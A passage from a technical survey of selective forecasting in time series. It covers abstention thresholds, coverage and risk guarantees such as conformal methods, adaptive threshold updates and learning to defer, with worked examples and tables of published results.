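The formulas for the best stretch still apply if the step risks include this build-up, but a variance output trained only on the next step leaves it out. Suppose a series changes each day by a random amount with variance 1. The true risks for four days are 1, 2, 3 and 4, but a one-step variance output would return 1 for each day. With $\gamma=2.5$, the system should issue forecasts only for the first two days, but it would issue them for all four.

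*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a related idea to train models that predict step by step. It ends a simulated sequence early if an ensemble becomes too uncertain. The resulting model's errors grew more slowly over long horizons than those of a model trained on sequences of eight steps. The method changes only the training, so the finished model still forecasts every step.

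Uncertainty estimates can also be less reliable for later steps. In tests on 48 real series, *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) found that every method's prediction intervals contained the outcome less often as the horizon grew. If a variance output understates later risks in the same way, using it to choose where to cut off a forecast will leave the forecast too long.

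### Choosing when to forecast, without a model of the data

A separate line of theory makes no assumption about how the data arise. *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Drucker, 2011) studies an endless sequence of zeros and ones, such as dry and rainy days. The forecaster must predict once what fraction of the next $N$ days will be rainy, but may choose both $N$ and when to predict. An opponent who knows the method fixes the sequence in advance but can't foresee the method's random choices.

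A puzzle from the same paper shows why the choices must be random. A frog needs one minute to cross a road, and at most one car will ever come. The opponent can time the car to hit the frog if it always crosses in the same minute, but if the frog picks one of 100 minutes at random, its chance of being hit is at most 1%.

Qiao and Valiant (2019), in *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, analyzed the forecasting problem for $n=2^k$ numbers between 0 and 1, where the task is to predict the average over a future period. Their method, which follows Drucker's, has three steps:

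1. Pick one of the $k$ block lengths 2, 4, 8, …, $2^k$ at random.
2. Divide the sequence into blocks of that length and pick one at random.
3. Observe the first half of the block and predict that the second half will have the same average.

The expected squared error is at most $1/k$ for every possible sequence, so it approaches zero as the sequence gets longer.

The proof works because a sequence can't vary a lot at every scale. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the averages of the two halves of a random block of length $2^j$, the variance of the whole sequence is

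$$\text{variance}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\mathbb E\big[(a_j-b_j)^2\big]}{4}\le\frac14.$$

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most ¼, so the $k$ expected squared differences add up to at most 1. The method's expected squared error is their average, which is at most $1/k$.

For the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, where $k=2$, the method with blocks of four predicts an average of 0 for the second half and has a squared error of 1. With blocks of two, it makes no error. For 0, 1, 0, 1, the results are reversed. The expected squared error is ½ for both sequences, and the opponent can't make both block lengths perform badly at once.

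This guarantee has little practical use because the error falls so slowly. With about a million steps, $k=20$ and the bound on the squared error is 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting 0.5 already guarantees at most 0.25. Halving the bound to 0.025 would take about a trillion steps. To be within 0.1 of the true fraction with 90% probability, Drucker's strategy allows for a sequence of $2^{4000}$ steps.

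Drucker asked whether a much shorter sequence might be enough. Qiao and Valiant constructed random sequences that vary at all scales and proved that every method has an expected squared error of at least $1/(64k)$ on them. A better method could therefore reduce the error only by a constant factor, and the required length would still grow exponentially. The simple method chooses when to forecast without looking at the data, so using a rejection score to choose would also gain at most a constant factor in the worst case.

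The forecaster must also be free to choose both when to forecast and how many steps to cover. Qiao and Valiant show that if either is fixed, or if the forecast must cover all the remaining steps, then for any sequence length, some sequence causes an expected squared error of at least 1/64. Full abstention has a fixed horizon, so the guarantee can't apply to it. Partial and interval abstention allow different lengths, but they usually have to provide many forecasts, while the forecaster in the theory makes only one.

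An accurate average may also be of little use. If a sequence alternates between 0 and 1, its average over many days is close to 0.5, which doesn't help someone who needs to know tomorrow's value. Qiao and Valiant extend the guarantee to some other summaries of a future period, such as how well the best model in a given class could fit the data from that period, but not to individual values.

Forecasters may also be limited to certain dates, such as a weekly planning meeting. Liu and Qiao (2025), in *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity*, found that the achievable accuracy depends on how evenly the allowed dates are spaced. Forecasts can be more accurate when the dates include a run of consecutive gaps whose total length is many times that of the longest gap in the run. With equal gaps, the error still approaches zero as the number of dates grows. For weekly meetings, a forecaster can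 treat each week's average as a single number, but the bound on the squared error is still 0.1 after 1,024 weeks, or almost 20 years. If each gap is twice as long as the one before, the last gap in any run makes up more than half of the run's length, so the worst-case error stays above a fixed level however long the sequence is.

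## Setting the threshold and keeping the promised coverage

A rejection score ranks windows but doesn't determine how many to drop. Users can fix the cost of a missing forecast, the share of windows that get a forecast, or the average error of the forecasts they receive:

| What the user fixes | Where the threshold goes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cost $\lambda$ of a dropped window | Where the expected error equals $\lambda$ | A score in the units of the error |
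| Target coverage $c$ | At the $c$-quantile of earlier scores | Earlier scores, without outcomes |
| Limit $r^*$ on selective risk | At the highest coverage with a selective risk of at most $r^*$ | Earlier scores and errors |

The choice matters most when every window becomes harder to forecast and the scores rise. A fixed cost then leads to more dropped windows, while repeatedly recalibrating the threshold to meet a coverage target keeps the number of forecasts the same but with larger errors.

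Costs are often hard to state. For example, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that it is not easy to put a price on an autopilot disengaging itself.

A coverage target is easier to set. If a new score is exchangeable with $N$ earlier ones and there are no ties, it is at or below the $k$-th smallest earlier score with probability $k/(N+1)$. With 99 earlier scores, accepting forecasts that score at or below the 80th smallest gives an average coverage of exactly 80%, even if the score is poor at identifying bad forecasts. *Distributional regression with reject option* (Dombry and Zaoui, 2025) applies the same principle to models that predict a whole distribution. It uses unlabeled data to fix the rejection rate, and its control of that rate holds for any data distribution.

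This is an average over many possible calibration samples, so a threshold set from a single sample can give higher or lower coverage. With 99 independent scores, the threshold's long-run coverage typically differs from 80% by about four percentage points. With 999, the difference is about 1.3 points. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends large holdout sets, thresholds averaged over several data splits, or cautious thresholds based on statistical bounds.

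### A guarantee on selective risk

A limit on selective risk requires more care. If a tester tries many thresholds on validation data and picks the loosest one that meets the limit, that threshold may have met it by luck, so its error on new data will often be higher.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, allows for this. The user chooses a limit $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$, and the algorithm looks for a threshold with

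$$\Pr\big(\text{selective risk}>r^*\big)<\delta,$$

where the probability is over the random draw of $m$ validation cases. It works as follows:

1. Sort the validation cases by score.
2. Try the middle threshold and count the $n$ accepted cases and the $e$ errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate by solving
$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom nj b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{k},\qquad k=\lceil\log_2 m\rceil.$$
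4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a looser threshold. Otherwise, try a stricter one. Stop after $k$ steps.

The bound $b$ is the error rate at which $e$ or fewer errors would occur with probability $\delta/k$. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ makes all $k$ bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. For example, 128 validation cases give $k=7$. If $\delta=0.05$ and a threshold accepts 100 cases with no errors, the bound is $1-(0.05/7)^{1/100}=4.8\%$, which is too high to support a limit of 1%.

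On a standard collection of small photographs, the classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of images without abstention. With the threshold set on about 5,000 validation images for an error limit of 1% and $\delta=0.001$, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The theorem covers the bound that the algorithm returns rather than the requested limit. The two were close in these tests, but Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that they can be far apart if the score ranks cases badly.

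### Why forecasts strain this guarantee

The formula for $b$ counts errors, so each case must be either right or wrong. A forecaster can count a forecast as wrong if its error exceeds a tolerance. The guarantee then limits how often the error of an issued forecast exceeds the tolerance, but not by how much.

For average error, a user can replace the formula with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires errors between 0 and a known maximum $B$. For one threshold fixed in advance and $n$ independent accepted windows with an average error of $\hat R$, the bound is

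$$R\le \hat R+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the ten-window example, the fair score has a selective risk of 2.25, and the maximum error is 10. If the same risk were measured on 100 accepted windows, with $\delta=0.05$, the bound would add a margin of 1.22, giving 3.47. That is higher than the error of 3 with nothing dropped. Reducing the margin to 0.25 takes about 2,400 accepted windows. Real forecast errors often have no maximum, so the user has to cap them, and the guarantee then applies only to the capped errors.

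The algorithm also requires independent cases from a distribution that doesn't change. Suppose it accepts 960 consecutive hourly windows with a 96-hour horizon, and none fails. If the windows were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for a single threshold would be 0.3%. But the windows cover only about ten non-overlapping horizons. If all windows within a horizon fail or succeed together, the correct bound is $1-0.05^{1/10}=26\%$.

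### Guarantees for errors of any size

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) addresses the first problem. Its method, SCoRE, handles any error that the user can scale to between 0 and 1, including a capped squared error. Its two guarantees hold for finite samples if the calibration and test cases are exchangeable.

One limits the zero-counted error: $\mathbb E[\ell\,g]\le r^*$. With $n$ calibration windows, scores $s_i$ and scaled errors $\ell_i$, the system issues a new forecast with score $s$ if

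$$\frac{1+\sum_{i:\,s_i\le s}\ell_i}{n+1}\le r^*.$$

The 1 in the numerator stands for the new window's error, which is unknown and so is set to its largest possible value. In the ten-window example, dividing each error by 10 scales them to between 0.1 and 1. Suppose $r^*=0.2$. The six safest windows have a total scaled error of 1, which gives (1 + 1)/11 ≈ 0.18. Including the seventh raises the total to 1.5 and the result to 0.23, which is above $r^*$. The system therefore issues a new forecast only if it scores below the seventh-safest window. Without the added 1, it could accept scores up to that of the ninth-safest. With thousands of windows, the added 1 makes a negligible difference.

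Bai and Jin note that a system can satisfy this guarantee by issuing a few fairly risky forecasts. This is the usual weakness of error measures that count withheld forecasts as zero error.

Their other guarantee limits the average error per issued forecast. For a batch of $m$ new windows, it is

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\sum_j \ell_j g_j}{\max(1,\sum_j g_j)}\right]\le r^*.$$

The method gives each window an e-value $E_j$, a non-negative number with $\mathbb E[\ell_jE_j]\le1$. A large e-value is evidence that the error is small. The system issues $\tau$ forecasts, where $\tau$ is the largest number for which at least $\tau$ windows have e-values of $m/(r^*\tau)$ or more. With $m=10$ windows and $r^*=0.5$, issuing five forecasts requires five e-values of at least 4. Unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, this one limits an average over repeated batches, so a single batch can exceed the limit.

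Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care. With 1,000 patients for calibration and 1,000 for testing, the realized squared error stayed close to the target. In simulations, thresholds based on Hoeffding-type bounds allowed far fewer predictions than SCoRE did. Separate patients are much closer to exchangeable than successive windows of one time series.

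Selective risk is harder to control than zero-counted error because stricter thresholds don't always lower it. In the ten-window example, it rose from 2.22 to 2.25 when coverage fell from 0.9 to 0.8. Standard conformal risk control, a general method for limiting an expected loss, requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Angelopoulos (2026) notes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the method can fail arbitrarily badly without this property. His replacement theorem covers losses that lack it if the threshold algorithm is stable, meaning its results stay close to those of a reference algorithm that controls the risk on the full data.

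*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) suggests applying conformal risk control to a loss that penalizes both errors and abstentions. Chow's cost is such a loss, but it isn't monotone either, because issuing a forecast replaces the abstention penalty $\lambda$ with the forecast's error, which may be lower or higher.

### When the scores drift

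All these methods compare a new score with earlier ones, and the comparison is less reliable when successive values depend on each other. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) studied how much this dependence reduces the coverage of prediction intervals, which use the same kind of quantile as a coverage threshold. In a simulation where each error shared noise with the previous $t$ errors, intervals lost coverage roughly in proportion to $t/n$, where $n$ is the number of calibration points. They prove a bound of this kind for stationary series whose dependence fades over time, whereas an earlier bound was proportional to $\sqrt{t/n}$. With 24 hours of dependence and 2,400 hours of data, $t/n$ is 1% and $\sqrt{t/n}$ is 10%.

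Dependence alone therefore doesn't necessarily move average coverage far from its target, but a change in the series can. Suppose validation scores run evenly from 1 to 10, and a threshold of 5 keeps half of the windows. If every test score is 6 higher, the system drops every window, and if every score is 6 lower, it keeps them all. Neither shift changes the order of the windows, so an evaluation based only on ranking would not detect the problem.

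### FiTEM's targets and results

FiTEM, which adds an energy decoder to a pre-trained forecaster, shows how large the gap between target and realized coverage can be. Brusokas and colleagues report both the error reduction and the realized coverage, averaged over three datasets. The percentages in the column headings are the shares of the target dataset used for training:

| Forecaster fine-tuned? | Target | Timer, 5% | Timer, 20% | Timer-XL, 5% | Timer-XL, 20% |
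|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10% | 15.8% at 34.3% | 4.2% at 27.9% | 21.9% at 27.2% | 56.4% at 5.1% |
| No | 30% | 8.8% at 60.4% | 7.0% at 34.5% | 26.0% at 39.4% | 38.1% at 14.4% |
| No | 50% | 8.8% at 60.4% | 3.0% at 70.0% | 28.1% at 41.8% | 18.8% at 38.9% |
| No | 70% | 7.2% at 70.8% | −0.5% at 84.8% | 26.9% at 45.8% | 12.5% at 54.1% |
| No | 90% | 6.6% at 74.2% | −1.6% at 98.0% | 21.4% at 67.2% | 2.9% at 79.7% |
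| Yes | 10% | 41.0% at 10.3% | 44.2% at 20.2% | 46.2% at 23.6% | 22.9% at 5.1% |
| Yes | 30% | 25.3% at 29.5% | 41.3% at 27.0% | 36.3% at 36.6% | 18.8% at 10.6% |
| Yes | 50% | 25.7% at 42.2% | 14.0% at 64.2% | 35.4% at 39.7% | 11.8% at 46.9% |
| Yes | 70% | 25.2% at 45.9% | 8.0% at 70.3% | 24.2% at 50.9% | 11.1% at 53.9% |
| Yes | 90% | 9.4% at 74.7% | 3.6% at 87.0% | 20.9% at 69.0% | 11.3% at 66.2% |

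Realized coverage missed the target by an average of 13 percentage points. For Timer-XL without fine-tuning, a 10% target produced 27.2% coverage with the smaller training share and 5.1% with the larger one.

The headline reduction of 56.4% comes from a configuration that kept 5.1% of the windows. With hourly data over a four-month test period, that is about 150 windows, which could all come from a single week. The other headline figure, a 35.4% reduction for coverage targets of 50% and above, comes from a system that kept 39.7% of the windows. The largest reduction among results that kept at least half of the windows is 24.2%. All figures are the second best of three runs.

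Comparing results at the same target coverage instead of the same realized coverage can reverse a conclusion. At a 10% target, the unmodified Timer-XL gives a reduction of 56.4% with the larger training share and 21.9% with the smaller one. At a realized coverage of about 39%, the reduction is 18.8% with the larger share and 26.0% with the smaller one.

The coarse energy intervals explain some of the missed targets, since they allow only certain coverages. Drift between the calibration and test data may explain others.

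### Thresholds from test data and from validation data

Xie and Alsinglawi tested the same scores with two kinds of threshold. One comes from the test scores themselves, so it keeps exactly the requested share and tests only the ranking. The other comes from validation scores and stays fixed during the test. These are the error reductions for structural energy, their score for disagreement between linked variables, at a target of 50%:

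| Dataset and forecaster | Test-set threshold | Validation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, Autoformer | 18.7% | 68.3% |
| ETTh2, PatchTST | 24.1% | 39.0% |
| ETTh2, TimesNet | −26.0% | 0.0% |
| ETTm2, PatchTST | 2.5% | no forecasts issued |
| Electricity, PatchTST | 15.1% | 25.7% |
| Weather, PatchTST | 20.7% | 14.5% |
| Traffic, PatchTST | −3.1% | −9.0% |

In the first Traffic result, the error rose from 0.5903 to 0.6087, so the 3.1% gain printed in the paper should be a 3.1% loss.

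Thresholds set on validation data accepted no test windows in six of 168 combinations of dataset, forecaster, coverage target and score. Three of the six used structural energy and three used the energy from the Time-Energy Model. TimesNet's error on ETTh2 with structural energy was 0.2629 at all three coverage targets, the same as with nothing dropped, so the threshold had probably accepted every window. Forecasts with larger values have higher structural energy, so a change in the level of a series could cause either failure.

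Xie and Alsinglawi don't report the realized coverage for thresholds set on validation data, so readers can't compare the largest gains at equal coverage. For PatchTST on the Electricity dataset, the validation threshold with a 90% coverage target reduced error by 17.7%. Thresholds set on the test data, using the same scores, reduced it by 2.5% at 90% coverage and 15.1% at 50%. The validation threshold therefore probably kept fewer than half of the windows.

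The same gap affects their comparison of the two scores. With validation thresholds, structural energy had a lower error than the Time-Energy Model's energy in all nine repeated runs with PatchTST and seven of nine with Autoformer. Either score may have had the lower error in some runs because it kept fewer windows. The comparison also covers only settings where all three seeds produced usable results, which leaves out some of the cases where thresholds carried over worst.

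### Recalibrating on recent scores

The simplest remedy is to recompute the quantile before each forecast, using the latest scores instead of those from a fixed validation set.

The number of recent scores used to set the threshold determines how quickly it adapts. Suppose a system uses the latest 200 scores to keep 80% of windows, and every new score then exceeds all the old ones because conditions have changed. The system will drop about 40 windows in a row before new scores make up a fifth of the 200 and the threshold rises. With 50 scores, it would drop about ten, but the threshold would fluctuate more when conditions are stable.

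Recalibration restores coverage but does not restore accuracy. If scores rise because the series has become harder to forecast, dropping more windows under the old threshold was correct. A user who cares about error should therefore check recent errors before loosening the threshold.

### Updating the threshold after every window

Gibbs and Candès proposed a gradual alternative for prediction intervals in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). If intervals should miss a share $\alpha$ of outcomes, their method adjusts the working level $\alpha_t$ after each outcome:

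$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if not, and $\eta$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next interval wider. The share of misses converges to $\alpha$ even if the data keep changing.

The same idea can control how often a system issues forecasts. Let $q_t$ be the threshold on the rejection score, and let $g_t$ be 1 if the system issues the forecast and 0 if it drops the window. The update is

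$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(c-g_t).$$

With $c=0.8$ and $\eta=0.5$, six windows might go as follows:

| Window | Threshold | Score | Decision | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | issue | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | drop | 5.3 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 7.0 | drop | 5.7 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 5.5 | issue | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 5.8 | drop | 6.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 5.8 | issue | 5.9 |

Each dropped window raises the threshold four times as much as an issued forecast lowers it, so the threshold settles where the system issues four forecasts for every window it drops. Adding up the updates over $T$ windows gives

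$$\text{realized coverage}=c-\frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta\,T}.$$

In the example, this is 0.8 − 0.9/3 = 0.5, which matches the three forecasts issued. If all scores lie between 0 and $S$ and the threshold starts in that range, the threshold can't move by more than $S+\eta$. Coverage therefore differs from the target by at most $(S+\eta)/(\eta T)$ for any data. For $S=10$ and 1,000 windows, this bound is 2.1 percentage points.

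This guarantee is weaker than it looks. A system could satisfy it by issuing no forecasts for one month and every forecast for the next four, and the guarantee would hold even if the score had no information about error. Windows 5 and 6 have the same score, but the system issued only one of the two forecasts because the threshold moved between them.

A larger step adapts faster but makes such reversals more common. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 for their intervals and found that much smaller steps worked like no adaptation. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the method as highly sensitive to the step size.

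The update can target error instead of coverage, as in an algorithm for classifiers from *Online selective conformal inference* (2025). To keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below $\alpha$, the algorithm raises the required confidence by $\eta(1-\alpha)$ after a wrong answer and lowers it by $\eta\alpha$ after a right one. For $\alpha=0.1$, one wrong answer cancels the effect of nine right ones.

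For numeric forecasts, the matching update after an issued forecast with error $\ell_t$ is $q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta(r^*-\ell_t)$. With a 96-step horizon, this update has to wait 96 steps for the full error. After a run of large errors, the threshold may also fall below every score, so the system issues nothing and gets no more updates. Forecasters can avoid this because the outcome of a time series usually arrives even when no forecast was issued. The system can keep making forecasts for the dropped windows, without releasing them, and check when they become accurate again.

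### Guarantees when data shift or depend on the past

Bai and Jin extend SCoRE to cases where some inputs become more common and others rarer. They weight each calibration window by how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were before. Both guarantees still hold exactly if the user knows the weights, but only in the limit of large samples if the user has to estimate them. The estimated weights must then converge to the true ones, unless the user also adjusts them with a model of the expected error, in which case either the weights or the model must converge to the truth.

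*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights also reduce the useful amount of data. A common way to estimate this amount is to divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. If 50 of 1,000 calibration windows have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, the 1,000 windows are worth about 180 equally weighted ones.

The method assumes that the same input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. When a shop's competitor closes, the same past sales are followed by higher sales than before, and reweighting old windows cannot correct for that.

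Xu and Lu (2026), in *StreamLTT*, drop the assumptions of independence and stability. Their method certifies decision rules, such as a list of possible thresholds, on a stream of data. The user must fix the list in advance. At each step, a rule has an expected loss given everything known just before the outcome, and the method tests whether the average of these expected losses over $N$ steps exceeds a limit $r^*$. For losses between 0 and $B$ with an observed average of $\hat L$, the p-value is

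$$p=\exp\left(-\frac{2N\max(0,\,r^*-\hat L)^2}{B^2}\right).$$

After a correction for testing several rules, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every certified rule has an average expected loss of at most $r^*$ over those $N$ steps. The user may then choose any certified rule, such as the one with the highest coverage.

Assigning each dropped window a loss of $r^*$ makes this a test of selective risk. The average loss is then $cR+(1-c)r^*$, which is at most $r^*$ exactly when the selective risk $R$ is at most $r^*$.

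In the earlier example of the fair score, the coverage is 0.8, the selective risk is 2.25, the maximum error is 10 and the limit is 2.5. The average loss is 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.3, and reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires about 3,750 steps. Each outcome must arrive before the next decision, so 96-hour horizons cannot overlap, and 3,750 of them take 41 years.

Xu and Lu's other test replaces the maximum error with an estimate of how much the losses vary. If the losses vary as they do in the ten-window example, about 90 horizons, or one year of data, are enough. This test's guarantee holds only in the limit of large $N$, and only if the estimate of the variation is consistent. Xu and Lu give an estimator for losses of 0 or 1, so users who want to limit average error need to supply their own. They report that, on seven forecasting datasets, the method certified rules much closer to the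 limit than alternatives did, while false certifications stayed near the allowed rate.

Even this guarantee covers only the test period. It doesn't assume that conditions stay the same, so it doesn't extend to later months. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives a similarly limited guarantee, an upper bound on selective risk over a recent batch of cases, for losses between 0 and 1. The bound is calculated from a random sample whose outcomes someone has checked, and it is valid no matter when the checking stops.

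### What happens to the dropped windows

Someone usually still needs a number for a dropped window. A person may make the forecast, a simpler model may take over, or the user may wait for more data. The error of the whole system is the total risk from Chow's rule, with the fallback's average error on the dropped windows, $F$, in place of the fixed cost $\lambda$:

$$\text{whole-system error}=c\,R+(1-c)\,F.$$

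In the ten-window example, the fallback helps if $F$ is below 6.

The threshold with the lowest selective risk is rarely the best for the whole system. Suppose the fallback has an error of 4 on every window. Dropping only the window with an error of 10 gives a whole-system error of (20 + 4)/10 = 2.4. Dropping four windows lowers selective risk from 2.22 to 1.67, but raises the whole-system error to (10 + 16)/10 = 2.6, because the fallback is worse than the model on two of the three extra windows.

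Coverage errors also change how many forecasts the fallback must handle. Suppose analysts expect to handle the 10% of 1,000 forecasts that the model drops. At FiTEM's realized coverage of 67.2% for a 90% target, they would receive 328 forecasts instead of 100. Dropped windows also tend to cluster in volatile periods, so some days can bring far more work than the analysts can do, even when average coverage for the year is on target.

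Waiting works only if new data arrive before the decision is due. If a series changes each day by a random amount with variance 1, a forecast four days ahead has an expected squared error of 4. Waiting one day lowers this to 3, so the delay is worthwhile if the harm it causes is less than 1 in the same units.

### Learning when to defer

A rejection score estimates the model's error, but the choice between the model and a fallback also depends on the fallback's error. Suppose the model has expected errors of 9 and 4 on two windows, and the fallback has expected errors of 12 and 1. A threshold between 4 and 9 on the model's error sends only the first window to the fallback, for a total error of 12 + 4 = 16. Sending only the second window instead gives 9 + 1 = 10.

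Learning to defer estimates the expected loss both from using the model's own prediction and from handing the decision to an expert. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply it to forecasting in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*. At each step, their system either issues its own forecast or gets one from an outside expert for a fee, choosing the option with the lowest expected squared error plus any fee.

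The system must choose before it sees the expert's forecast $H$, so it uses

$$\mathbb E[(H-Y)^2]=(\mathbb E[H]-\mathbb E[Y])^2+\operatorname{Var}(H)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(H,Y).$$

Suppose the outcome has a variance of 4 and the system forecasts its mean, so the system's expected error is 4. An expert's forecasts have the same mean, a variance of 3 and a covariance of 3 with the outcome. Their expected error is 0 + 3 + 4 − 6 = 1, so the expert's forecast is worth a fee of up to 3. If the expert's forecasts were unrelated to the outcome, their expected error would be 7.

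The system learns these quantities from an archive of every expert's past forecasts. During use, it sees only the forecasts it pays for. Its model has a hidden regime that can change over time and a state that the experts share, so the system also uses one expert's forecast to update its estimates for the others.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that, over $T$ steps, the total expected cost exceeds that of an ideal chooser with the same information by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt T$. One version of the proof requires that one of the fitted models be exactly right and that the system's observations reveal the differences in cost. Another allows small model errors but requires enough archive data to rule out the inaccurate models.

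They compared the system with eight other methods for choosing between forecasts on three datasets. Each had four experts, all of them regression models:

| Dataset | Fee | Cost, their system | Cost, best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 0.22 | 0.954 | 0.966 | −1.2% |
| Jena | 0 | 2.502 | 2.768 | −9.6% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 2.321 | 2.360 | −1.7% |

The largest gain is weak evidence about abstention. When consulting an expert carried no penalty, the system did so at every step on Jena and Melbourne, so its advantage came from choosing the right expert. On Delhi, it consulted one on only eight of 472 steps.

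In a separate test on Jena, the share of steps with a consultation fell from 100% to 0% as the fee rose from 0 to 6.4, and it was 60.6% at a fee of 0.8. The system had the lowest cost at every fee below 6.4 and tied with the best alternatives at 6.4. The main comparisons don't include a simple threshold on the system's own expected error, so they don't show how much a forecaster gains by modeling the fallback as well. They also don't include human experts, whose accuracy may fall as they receive more forecasts.

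## What accuracy is gained at what coverage

The accuracy gained by dropping forecasts depends on how unevenly the error is spread over the windows and on how many of the bad windows the score finds. Dropping windows would not change the average error if every window had the same error. But if 5% of the windows accounted for a third of the total error, a score that found all of them could cut the average error by about 30% at 95% coverage.

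### The shape of the curve

The oracle ranks windows perfectly, so its curve depends only on how the errors are spread. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has many small errors and a few large ones. To reach coverage $c$, the oracle drops every error above $-\ln(1-c)$. In this distribution, errors above any threshold exceed it by 1 on average, so the dropped errors average $1-\ln(1-c)$. Taking their total away from the full error and dividing by $c$ gives the share of the mean error that remains:

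$$\frac{1-(1-c)\big(1-\ln(1-c)\big)}{c}=1+\frac{1-c}{c}\ln(1-c).$$

At 80% coverage, the dropped fifth has 2.61 times the average error, which leaves (1 − 0.2 × 2.61)/0.8 = 60%. Other distributions give flatter or steeper curves:

| Coverage | Errors spread evenly from 0 to a maximum | Exponential errors | Squares of normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 84% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 62% |
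| 80% | 80% | 60% | 44% |
| 70% | 70% | 48% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% | 14% |

The last column applies to MSE for single-step forecasts with normally distributed errors. If the same forecasts were dropped, MAE at 80% coverage would fall only to 70% of its full-coverage value, compared with 44% for MSE. A study that reports MSE will therefore usually show larger gains than one that reports MAE.

A real score has a less regular curve. Let $R(c)$ be the selective risk and $m(c)$ the average error of the windows right at the threshold. Since $c\,R(c)$ is the total error of the kept windows, the slope is

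$$\frac{dR}{dc}=\frac{m(c)-R(c)}{c}.$$

Dropping a few more windows lowers the selective risk only if their average error is higher than that of the windows that remain. This always holds for the oracle unless the errors are equal. With a real score, the risk can fall at first and then rise as more windows are dropped, because the score may separate extreme windows from the rest but rank the rest badly.

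### How much of the oracle's gain is luck

The oracle drops the forecasts that turned out worst, including those that nobody could have known were risky. If every single-step forecast has a normal error with the same variance, the oracle cuts squared error by 56% at 80% coverage. But every input then has the same conditional risk, so no score based on inputs can do better than dropping forecasts at random. Stradiotti and colleagues' optimal rule breaks ties at random, so here it would keep each forecast with probability 0.8 and leave the expected error unchanged.

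Averaging over a horizon reduces this effect because good and bad luck partly cancel out. With independent errors of constant variance, the oracle's reduction at 80% coverage is 23% for a six-step horizon and about 5% for a 96-step horizon. In practice, errors at neighboring steps are usually correlated, so less of the luck cancels out.

When some windows are riskier than others, a score can attain part of the oracle's gain. Suppose 80% of single-step forecasts have normal errors with a variance of 1 and the other 20% have a variance of 4, so the MSE is 1.6. At 80% coverage, the best possible score drops the high-variance forecasts and reduces the MSE to 1, or by 37.5%. The oracle drops the forecasts with the largest actual errors and reduces it to 0.57, or by 65%. The best possible score therefore captures only 58% of the oracle's gain, and the remaining 42% comes from random variation that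 no score can predict.

Xie and Alsinglawi prove that if a share $\delta$ of the kept windows are ones the oracle would have dropped, and no error exceeds $B$, the selective risk is at most $B\delta$ above the oracle's. In the ten-window example at a coverage of 0.8, the fair score keeps eight windows, one of which the oracle would have dropped. With $\delta = 1/8$ and $B = 10$, the bound is 1.25, while the actual difference is 0.375. The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which each wrongly kept window has the maximum error and the window it displaced has none.

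### Error at each rejection level

Inácio and colleagues provide the most detailed error figures by rejection level. They used the metamodel, which predicts how a window's error will rank within its series, after adapting it to each new collection. The table shows the sMAPE of the kept forecasts at each requested rejection rate. The percentages in brackets are the share of the oracle's gain, calculated from the published errors:

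| Collection and network | Nothing dropped | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism monthly, KAN | 0.288 | 0.278 (34%) | 0.267 (45%) | 0.249 (53%) | 0.233 (57%) | 0.215 (63%) |
| Tourism monthly, NHITS | 0.307 | 0.295 (38%) | 0.284 (45%) | 0.264 (53%) | 0.244 (61%) | 0.226 (65%) |
| Tourism quarterly, KAN | 0.272 | 0.239 (89%) | 0.229 (78%) | 0.210 (74%) | 0.193 (73%) | 0.180 (72%) |
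| Tourism quarterly, NHITS | 0.304 | 0.278 (72%) | 0.266 (70%) | 0.245 (70%) | 0.229 (69%) | 0.211 (70%) |
| M1 quarterly, KAN | 0.143 | 0.124 (40%) | 0.115 (41%) | 0.061 (92%) | 0.050 (91%) | 0.042 (92%) |
| M1 quarterly, NHITS | 0.120 | 0.103 (47%) | 0.098 (42%) | 0.060 (86%) | 0.048 (89%) | 0.040 (90%) |

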